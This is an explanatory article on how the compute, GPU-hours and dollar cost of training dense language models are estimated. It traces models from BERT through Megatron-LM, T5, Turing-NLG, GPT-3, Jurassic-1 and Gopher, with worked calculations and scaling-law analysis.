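# The cost of training dense language models with more than 500 billion parameters

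## How the cost of a training run is calculated

Engineers estimate the dollar cost of a training run with a short series of calculations that starts from the size of the model and the amount of training text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For several years, developers improved language models mainly by making them bigger. Google's BERT, the largest model of its type in 2018, had 340 million parameters. By 2021, Microsoft and NVIDIA had trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion.

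Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, so the list for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". It also has a feed-forward part, which transforms each list separately. Both parts mostly multiply lists by matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The entries in these matrices are the model's parameters. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next.

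Training starts from random parameters. The model predicts the next token at each position in a passage, and the loss measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The training program then adjusts each parameter to reduce the loss slightly and repeats the process on more text. Pre-training is this process applied to a very large body of general text, before shorter stages that adapt the model to particular uses. Pre-training can take nearly all the computation. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a run in which it took 5.5 × 10^22 of 5.7 × 10^22 operations.

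A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of them.

### Counting the operations

The computation in a training run is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. To pass one token through a matrix with n parameters, the chip multiplies each parameter by one of the numbers that represent the token and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2n FLOPs. The forward pass repeats this for every matrix in the model, from the input text to the prediction.

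The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes two results at each matrix. The first is how the loss would change if each parameter changed, which the training program uses to adjust the parameters. The second is how the loss would change if the matrix's inputs changed. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so the calculation needs this result to continue to that layer. Each result takes a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so each adds 2n operations per token. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, gives the total as 2n + 2n + 2n = 6n per token.

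Adding up all the matrices and all the tokens gives

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate at OpenAI, and most later work follows them. N and D are plain factors, so doubling either one doubles the compute. In a dense model, then, every added parameter costs six more operations on every token of the training text. For a mixture-of-experts model N has to be the active parameters only, which is how *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts.

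The formula is approximate and can overestimate or underestimate the number of operations. It overestimates if N includes the embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up a token takes almost no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues therefore left the embedding out of N. The formula underestimates because it omits the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. These comparisons have no parameters of their own, and their number per token grows with the length of the passage. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the tutorial *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, puts the extra operations at T/(8W) of the rest, where T is the passage length in tokens and W is the length of each token's list. For a passage of 4,096 tokens and a list of 8,192 numbers, that is about 6%. The extra equals everything else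 only at around 64,000 tokens. *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-generating model, gives half as much extra, because each token needs comparing only with the tokens before it.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares a detailed count of operations with 6 × N × D for the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The detailed count is 12% higher for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% higher for the 70-billion-parameter model. The 20% figure is probably too high, because the dimensions in the paper's table for that model imply about 83 billion parameters. For dense pre-training on passages of ordinary length, a reasonable estimate of the error is about 10%, which is small compared with the uncertainties in later steps of the calculation.

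There is a larger difference between the operations that training requires and those the chips carry out. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing them all takes about 84 terabytes of memory in the tutorial's example of a 64-layer model working on 4 million tokens at once. Engineers often discard many of these results and recompute them when needed. If they recompute everything, the chips do a second forward pass and the total rises from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes the repeated pass in its count. Other reports may leave it out, so two correct counts for the same run can differ by a third.

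The factor of 6 is also specific to pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has generated, and generating that text takes additional computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 or 10 operations per parameter per token in this case.

### From operations to GPU-hours

The chips that do this arithmetic are mostly GPUs, processors that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Manufacturers state a peak rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 312 teraFLOP/s (312 × 10^12 FLOP/s) for NVIDIA's A100 and 989 teraFLOP/s for its successor, the H100. These rates are for 16-bit numbers, the usual format in training.

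No training run reaches the peak. Model utilisation is the share of it that goes into the 6 × N × D operations, leaving out repeated work. Engineers get it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, and dividing by the peak. With it the rest of the chain follows:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × model utilisation × 3600)

days = GPU-hours ÷ (number of GPUs × 24)

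dollars = GPU-hours × price of a GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, whatever it achieves in that hour.

Take a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. Training compute is 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Suppose each GPU delivers a useful 100 teraFLOP/s, roughly a third of an A100's peak. In an hour it gets through 3.6 × 10^17 operations, so the run takes about 333 GPU-hours. That is two weeks on one GPU, or under two days on eight if they lose no efficiency by working together. A dense model with 500 billion parameters, trained on the same text at the same rate, would need 500 times as much, about 167,000 GPU-hours. (Whether 20 billion tokens would be a sensible amount of text for it is a separate matter, that of compute-optimal training.)

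*EngGPT2* reports that pre-training took about 235,000 A100 GPU-hours at an average utilisation of 21%, or 65.5 useful teraFLOP/s per GPU. Multiplying the GPU-hours by this rate gives the 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP already mentioned. The developers calculated the operations from the GPU-hours, so the agreement doesn't independently test the formula. The figures do show how much depends on utilisation, since at 42% the same training would have taken half the GPU-hours.

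Published utilisations vary widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40% to 70% for the largest runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% during steady training but 18% averaged over all steps, because the system was slow to warm up after each restart. The causes are mostly unrelated to the arithmetic itself. A GPU may be waiting for data from its own memory or from other GPUs. When it is waiting for its own memory, it can look fully busy while model utilisation drops, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026).

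Utilisation also varies with model size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports training Romanian models of five sizes on the same four H100s. Utilisation was poor for the smallest, with 160 million parameters, because each step had so little arithmetic that fixed overheads took up much of the time. It was highest for the mid-sized models and fell again at 6 billion parameters. Training all five took 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP in 5,682 GPU-hours, about 45% of peak.

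The formula has no separate terms for memory and communication. When a model is too large for one GPU and its parts must keep exchanging results, training takes more GPU-hours for the same number of operations. The formula accounts for all of this extra time as lower utilisation.

### Two prices for a GPU-hour

The simpler price is cloud rental, which is what a provider charges for one GPU for one hour, including electricity and the network between the machines. This price depends on how it is measured. For the H100 in mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertised offers.

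Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, allow for this by using ranges of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and 15% to 35% utilisation, on a chip with the H100's peak rate but slower memory and connections. For the small model above, these ranges give 96 to 225 GPU-hours and a cost of about $145 to $675. The operation count is the same at both ends, so the nearly fivefold spread comes from price and utilisation, which developers seldom publish.

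The other method prices hardware that the developer owns. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, start from what it costs to buy a chip together with its share of the server and the network. They then charge the training run for the value that this hardware loses while the run occupies it, which is the amortised cost:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

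The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value, which Cottier and colleagues take from how quickly newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. So $10,000 of hardware costs the run about 37 cents an hour. They add the cost of electricity separately, based on the chip's power draw, cooling overhead and the local price of energy. On average, the chips make up 44% of the total, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

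The rental method gives figures about twice as high on average as the amortised method. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) write in their summary of *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that rental overestimates the cost of many of the largest models, because their developers own the hardware. Part of the gap, however, exists because the amortised method omits the cost of the data-centre building and the people who run it, which a cloud provider has to recover. The true cost to a developer that owns its hardware probably lies between the two figures.

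Neither method shows how much money a developer needs to start a run. Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortised hardware and energy cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, and the cost of buying the hardware that trained it at $800 million. The smaller figure is the better measure of what the run used up, because the developer still has the machines afterwards. But to do the run, a developer would have needed either $800 million or a provider willing to rent out that much hardware.

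### What the price of a final run leaves out

This calculation covers only the final training run, which produces the model that the developer releases. It leaves out the smaller experiments and failed attempts that come before that run, and the evaluation and fine-tuning that come after. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute in total as the final run alone. Staff are a further cost. For the four models they studied closely (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost when their equity is included, and no more than a third when it is not. The estimates exclude the cost of acquiring the training text.

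Denain and Wu looked at the spending of whole companies and found that final training runs made up a still smaller share. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). Total spending was therefore four to ten times the cost of the final runs, a ratio well above most of Cottier and colleagues' range. The two estimates measure different things, however, because a company's total also includes basic research, synthetic data generation, and models it never releases, none of which belongs to the development of any one model. Denain and Wu also caution that their shares measure spending, not operations. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of operations is probably larger than its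 share of spending.

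## From BERT to Turing-NLG: 340 million to 17 billion parameters, 2018 to 2020

BERT-Large, the biggest version of Google's 2018 model, took little computation to train by later standards. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that training its 340 million parameters took four days on 64 TPU chips, Google's processors for matrix arithmetic. BERT learns to fill in words hidden from a passage instead of predicting the next token, but the arithmetic per token is much the same. Training ran for 1 million steps of up to 128,000 tokens each, or at most 128 billion tokens, and so needed at most 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because 90% of the steps used passages a quarter of the full length.

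OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives the amount of training text (40 gigabytes, from 8 million web pages) but not the hardware or training time.

GPT-2 was already about as large as a model could be and still fit on one GPU. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, which announced a later model, puts the limit at 1.3 billion parameters, even for a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. At 2 bytes each, those parameters occupy only 2.6 gigabytes, but during training the GPU also stores how the loss would change with each parameter, the running averages that Adam (the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters) keeps for each one, and the intermediate results used in the backward pass.

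Using more GPUs does not by itself raise this limit. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text, and the GPUs combine their results before each parameter update. This speeds up training, but the whole model still has to fit on each GPU.

### Splitting a layer across GPUs

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2019) got past the limit by dividing each layer's matrices among several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Google's Mesh-TensorFlow software could already divide matrices this way, but developers had to rewrite their models to use it. NVIDIA's version only required adding a few communication operations to ordinary code.

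The feed-forward part of a layer shows how it works. It multiplies a token's list of numbers by a matrix A, which makes the list longer (usually four times), applies a simple function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a matrix B, which restores the original length. Suppose the list is (1, 2), the function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices have these rows:

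A: (1, 0, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 0, 1)

B: (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1)

On a single GPU, multiplying by A gives (3, −2, 2, 1), the function turns this into (3, 0, 2, 1), and multiplying by B gives (4, 3).

Now let GPU 1 hold the left two columns of A and the top two rows of B, while GPU 2 holds the rest. GPU 1 calculates (3, −2), which becomes (3, 0), and multiplying that by its half of B gives (3, 0). GPU 2 calculates (2, 1), and multiplying that by its half of B gives (1, 3). The right answer is the sum of the two results, (4, 3). The GPUs therefore perform an all-reduce, an operation that adds together the lists held by all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total.

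If each GPU held one row of A instead, it would have only part of every number when it applied the function. GPU 1 would get (1, 0, 2, 0) and GPU 2 would get (2, 0, 0, 2), which add up to (3, 0, 2, 2) instead of the correct (3, 0, 2, 1). To avoid this error, the GPUs would have to add their results before applying the function, when the list is longest. Cutting A by columns and B by rows requires only one all-reduce in the forward pass, at the end.

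The backward pass needs an all-reduce too. Both GPUs started from the same list (1, 2), and each number in it affected the loss through both halves of A. Each GPU can compute only the effect through its own half, so the GPUs have to add their results before passing the sum down to the layer below.

Attention is even easier to divide, because an attention layer consists of many smaller operations, called heads, that run in parallel. Each GPU takes some of the heads, and the matrix that combines their outputs is cut by rows, like B. This adds one more all-reduce in each direction, so each transformer layer needs four, two forward and two backward. A model with 72 layers needs 288 for every micro-batch, the small slice of text that the GPUs process at one time.

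All this communication makes tensor parallelism a poor way to speed up a small model. When Shoeybi and colleagues split a 1.2-billion-parameter model over more GPUs without increasing the text per step, two GPUs were 1.64 times as fast as one, and eight were only 2.98 times as fast, so the eight used about 2.7 times as many GPU-hours for the same work. The method is much more efficient when the model grows with the number of GPUs. With 8.3 billion parameters on eight GPUs, each GPU ran at 77% of the speed of a single GPU training the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

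### Three larger models

The largest model Shoeybi and colleagues trained had 8.3 billion parameters. They used 512 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, the generation before the A100, divided into 64 replicas (complete copies of the model) of eight GPUs each. Each replica processed different text. The run had 300,000 steps of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of 157 billion tokens. At the reported 2.1 days per 68,507 steps, it took about nine days, or 113,000 GPU-hours. They trained smaller models for the same number of steps, and the larger models predicted text better. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 19.3 for 355 million parameters, 12.8 for 2.5 billion and 10.8 for 8.3 billion.

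Google's T5-11B appeared the same autumn. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, trained it on about 1 trillion tokens, using Mesh-TensorFlow to divide the model. They went from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters mainly by making the feed-forward matrices four times as wide, because chips like the TPU are most efficient on large matrix multiplications. A later Google study, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), reports that training took 20 days on 512 third-generation TPUs and used 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP and 86 megawatt-hours of electricity.

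The estimate 6 × N × D gives about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP for T5, which is roughly 60% too high, probably because T5 has separate stacks of layers for input and output, and most tokens pass through only the input stack. T5 still counts as dense in the usual sense, since it has no mechanism for choosing which parameters a token uses.

Microsoft's Turing-NLG (2020) had 17 billion parameters in 78 layers. With NVIDIA's software alone, each replica would have needed 16 V100s. Microsoft reduced this to four with ZeRO. In ordinary data parallelism, every replica stores an identical copy of Adam's running averages, whereas ZeRO divides one copy among the replicas. The run's 64 replicas therefore needed 256 GPUs instead of 1,024.

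Microsoft did not publish the training time, but the announcement gives the same number of steps and tokens per step as for the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM, so training took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the useful rate per GPU in NVIDIA's run, about 19 teraFLOP/s, the 256 GPUs would have taken around 38 days. This estimate is rough because ZeRO affects training speed as well as memory use.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
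|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 340 million | 64 TPUs | 4 | at most 2.6 × 10^20 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 512 V100s | about 9 | 7.8 × 10^21 |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 11 billion | 512 TPUs (v3) | 20 | 4.05 × 10^22 |
| Turing-NLG | 2020 | 17 billion | 256 V100s | not disclosed | 1.6 × 10^22 |

T5-11B has 32 times as many parameters as BERT-Large but took at least 150 times as much compute, because it also trained on more text. Turing-NLG is larger than T5-11B but took less than half as much compute, because it trained on about a sixth as many tokens.

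### Why one server is the limit

A server usually holds eight or sixteen GPUs. In the V100 servers that Shoeybi and colleagues used, the links between GPUs inside a server carried 300 gigabytes per second. The connection to other servers carried 100 gigabytes per second, and all 16 GPUs shared it. Tensor parallelism therefore works best when all the GPUs that share a layer are in the same server, and the server's total memory then limits the size of the model.

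Shoeybi and colleagues expected their 16-GPU servers to run out of memory at about 16 billion parameters. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* gives a limit of about 20 billion for a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s. Both figures work out to 32 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, a model with 500 billion parameters needs 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 25 of the A100 servers. Techniques such as ZeRO can lower the requirement, so the 20 billion limit depends on the software.

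The same paper gives a formula for how much data tensor parallelism moves. For each layer and micro-batch, each GPU communicates

8 × b × T × W × (g − 1)/g numbers

where b is the number of passages in the micro-batch, g is the number of GPUs sharing the layer, and T and W are again the passage length and the length of each token's list. The 8 comes from the four all-reduces, each of which moves the data about twice, once to add it up and once to distribute the total.

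NVIDIA's largest test model on a single A100 server had 18.4 billion parameters, 40 layers and a W of 6,144. For one passage of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 88 million numbers per layer, or about 7 gigabytes for the whole model at 2 bytes per number. Moving this data within the server caused almost no delay. Each GPU ran at 135 teraFLOP/s, against 137 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that fitted on one GPU.

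Each GPU sends data to other servers through a network card that carries 25 gigabytes per second. Sending 7 gigabytes would take 0.28 seconds, about as long as the GPU needs for all its arithmetic on that passage. The delay would be smaller in practice, because the GPUs in each server could add up their results before sending anything out, but it would recur with every micro-batch. Data parallelism also sends data between servers, but only once per step, however many micro-batches the step contains.

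Spreading a layer over more GPUs also reduces the computation each one does. In the 18.4-billion-parameter model, a GPU performs about 10,500 operations for every number it communicates when eight GPUs share a layer, and about 4,900 when sixteen do. The matrix slices get smaller too, and GPUs multiply small matrices less efficiently.

An experiment by the NVIDIA team confirmed that tensor parallelism works best within a single server. The team trained a model of about 162 billion parameters on 64 A100s, varying how it divided the work between tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different GPUs. Throughput was highest when eight GPUs, the number in one server, shared each layer.

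### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

The one-server limit may have influenced which models developers chose to build. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, collected the sizes of 238 notable machine-learning models from the 1950s to 2022. Among language models from 2020 onwards, they found many below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but very few in between.

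To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they fitted a steady exponential trend with random variation to the data, simulated it 10,000 times and measured the widest gap each time. The probability of a gap as large as the real one was about 1 in 100,000. When they fitted the trend to language models alone, where the gap is, the probability rose to 2%, which is much weaker evidence against chance. Some models did fall within the gap, including one from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters. Some developers also trained mid-sized versions of larger models, which the dataset left out because it included only the largest model from each paper. By 2022 the gap was already shrinking.

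Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap, suggested that above about 50 billion parameters, specially built computers become cheaper than ordinary cloud hardware. Villalobos and colleagues rejected this explanation because most models on both sides of the gap ran on chips that anyone could rent. Unequal access to computing power does not explain the gap well either, since the large companies that could afford mid-sized models did not build them.

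Villalobos and colleagues explain the one-server limit by the fixed amount of engineering work needed to cross it, which is worthwhile only if the model then becomes much larger. NVIDIA's measurements are consistent with this. A 39-billion-parameter model spread over two servers per replica, using tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between them, ran at 138 teraFLOP/s per GPU, slightly faster than the 18.4-billion-parameter model on one server. So once the software existed, crossing the limit took almost no extra GPU time. It is doubtful that the engineering work was enough to deter developers, and the practitioners whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not name it as a major factor.

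A similar threshold applies to running a finished model. One GPU can hold a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion, and the research collective EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta released OPT-175B to widen access to large models, even though running it took 16 GPUs.

Villalobos and colleagues found the most support for attributing the gap in model sizes to competition with GPT-3 rather than to hardware. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was ten times larger than any earlier dense language model, and developers who wanted to beat it mostly built something at least as large. Those who stayed below 20 billion parameters usually had other goals, such as testing a new method or building a model for Arabic or Japanese. One weakness of this explanation is that the word-representation model Word2vec had also made a tenfold jump in size, and no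 gap followed. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 was different because it raised training costs so much, and because developers by then had scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a larger model will improve.

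## GPT-3 and the 2020 scaling law: why developers added parameters

OpenAI chose the size of GPT-3 partly on the basis of experiments with much smaller models, which Kaplan and colleagues had published earlier in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that describes GPT-3, credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and training text.

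### Three power laws

The scaling-law team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run had 250,000 steps of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long. That makes 131 billion tokens, so a model trained on the whole collection read it nearly six times. The shape of a model turned out to matter little. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters (N), the amount of text (D) and the training compute (C), and it followed a power law in each:

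L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076, when text and training time are plentiful

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ D)^0.095, when the model is large enough

L(C) = (2.7 × 10^28 ÷ C)^0.050, when the developer splits the compute between parameters and tokens in the best way

For 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of one tenth for the correct token. For 15 billion it gives 1.93, a probability of about one in seven. The constants depend on how the text is cut into tokens, so the exponents are the more useful part. They determine how much the loss falls when a developer scales up:

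| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Text | 0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | about 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because additional compute is split between a larger model and more text. The trends were very regular across six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. But Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain them, and warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust them.

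### How to divide a fixed amount of compute

Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the model has to halve the text. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a model that stops training after S steps:

L = (6.5 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.077 + (2,100 ÷ S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. If a developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it for 1% fewer steps, the first term falls by about 0.077% and the second rises by about 0.76%. This lowers the total loss until the second term reaches about a tenth of the first. Developers therefore use the least compute to reach a given loss by training a large model and stopping while its loss is still 10% above its limit. Researchers usually trained until the loss was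 much closer to the limit, perhaps within 2%. Compared with that practice, stopping at 10% means training a model 2.7 times larger, which reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

Repeating the calculation for many budgets gives the allocation rule:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Under the 2020 scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be 155 times as large, but the text would increase only 6.5-fold. The rule also suited developers who could get more GPUs but did not want to wait longer, because nearly all the additional text goes into larger batches, which many GPUs can process at once. The number of steps rises by only about 7% for each tenfold increase in compute.

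Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". DeepMind contradicted this in 2022 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat larger ones.

### GPT-3: 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 174.6 × 10^9 parameters × 300 × 10^9 tokens), about twenty times as much as Turing-NLG. That is 9.5 times OpenAI's estimate for T5-11B, or about eight times the figure Google later published for it.

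The smaller versions of GPT-3 show how far OpenAI had moved towards larger models trained on fewer tokens. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model of the BERT type, has 355 million parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. The GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters took about the same compute to train, but it is more than seven times larger and trained on less than a sixth of the tokens.

The full GPT-3 had fewer parameters than the 2020 scaling law recommended for its training compute. For 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the constants that Kaplan and colleagues fitted give roughly 310 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens at their recommended batch size. OpenAI trained a model a little over half that size on twice as many tokens. By their formulas, this choice needs only about 20% more compute than the best split to reach the same loss, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. The constants come from models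 less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so the comparison is rough.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The training times usually quoted for the model are later estimates from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. Training would take about 288 years on one V100, or 2.5 million GPU-hours. On 1,024 A100s it would take 34 days, or about 836,000 GPU-hours, with each GPU running at 140 teraFLOP/s. That rate includes the repeated forward pass, so the useful rate is 105 teraFLOP/s and model utilisation is 34%.

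OpenAI tried to remove from GPT-3's training text any passages that also appeared in the tests it planned to use, but a bug left some of them in. Brown and colleagues write that the cost made it infeasible to train the model again. They dropped several tests that appeared almost entirely in the training text, and checked the others by scoring the model only on questions that did not overlap with the training text. Most scores hardly changed.

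### What the larger model could do

Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples before they could do a particular task well. GPT-3 could often work from a few dozen solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This is called few-shot learning. Stanford's AI Index (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability.

GPT-3 differed most from smaller models in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues asked each version 2,000 questions of each type, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only half the time and every other type less than 10% of the time. Memorisation does not explain the result, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the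 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

The jump in arithmetic accuracy looks more sudden than it probably was, because an answer with one wrong digit scores nothing. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 46% of the time gets the whole answer right about 10% of the time, and at 93% per digit it gets 80%. Accuracy on trivia questions rose more smoothly with size, and people's accuracy at telling the model's 200-word news articles from real ones fell from 55% for the 13-billion-parameter version to 52% for the full GPT-3. Even the full GPT-3 could not spell words backwards, and it did no better than chance at judging whether two sentences used a word in the same sense.

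These results mattered for spending decisions because a larger model would have looked like a poor purchase based on loss alone. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters takes 13.6 times the compute, but the loss given by L(N) falls by only 18%. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that smooth improvements in loss might hide apparent qualitative changes in ability, and GPT-3 was the first strong evidence of this at its scale.

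### Larger models, the same 300 billion tokens

The next developers copied GPT-3's approach and trained on about as many tokens. In 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion parameters. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) report in *Jurassic-1* that they trained it on 300 billion tokens with GPT-3's batch size and learning rate, using more than 800 GPUs for many months. But its vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, five times as many as GPT-3's, and includes whole phrases such as "bank accounts". The same English text therefore takes 28% fewer tokens, so Jurassic-1 was trained on about 39% more text than GPT-3 with nearly the same number of operations.

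DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models on 300 billion tokens each (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Scaling Language Models*, 2021).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |

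The allocation rule is a likelier reason for the constant number of training tokens than a shortage of text. Under that rule, Gopher's 1.6-fold increase in compute over GPT-3 would justify only 14% more text. Both developers had more text than they used. DeepMind had collected about 2.35 trillion tokens and used 12.8% of them. OpenAI had about 500 billion and left more than half of its largest source, filtered web pages, unused, while it repeated smaller sources such as Wikipedia up to three times because it considered them better.

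Rae and colleagues trained every model in the Gopher family on the same amount of the same text, so comparing them gives a fairly clean test of the effect of adding parameters alone. They compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models, the largest of which had 7.1 billion parameters, on 152 tasks. Gopher improved on the smaller models by more than 25% on 79 tasks, by less on 57, and not at all on the other 16. Accuracy on a reading test for high-school students rose from 31% with the 7.1-billion-parameter model to 72% with Gopher. The gains were largest in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine and the humanities, and smallest in mathematics, logic and common sense. Gopher did slightly worse than the smaller model in abstract algebra, though both were close to guessing.

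Among the smaller models, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, but Gopher's loss was notably higher than this trend predicted. The fixed amount of text may be part of the reason. Kaplan and colleagues had found diminishing returns from increasing either parameters or text alone, and had fitted a formula for the combined effect. If the formula still holds at Gopher's size, training on 300 billion tokens instead of unlimited text raises the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by less than 1%, but that of a 280-billion-parameter model by about 8%. The 16-bit format in which DeepMind stored the parameters of its two largest models may also have contributed, since DeepMind later found that it made training somewhat less effective.

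### The price of each further gain

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that diminishing returns follow from the power laws. Even when parameters and text grow together, the exponent of 0.050 means that each 10% reduction in loss takes 8.2 times the compute. Starting from GPT-3, the first such reduction would take 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about nine months on the 1,024 A100s that could train GPT-3 in 34 days. The second would take more than six years on the same machines. Under the allocation rule, the model would have about 800 billion parameters after the first reduction and nearly 4 trillion after the second.

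Some researchers thought in 2020 that making language models larger was no longer worthwhile. They pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Turing-NLG scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM, despite having twice as many parameters. Brown and colleagues responded that GPT-3 scored 76%, compared with 68% for Turing-NLG. That is about 2.4 points for each doubling of parameters, so the gains had not shrunk, although GPT-3 also trained on nearly twice as many tokens. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 86%, but this larger gain came as much from a better way of posing the question as from size.

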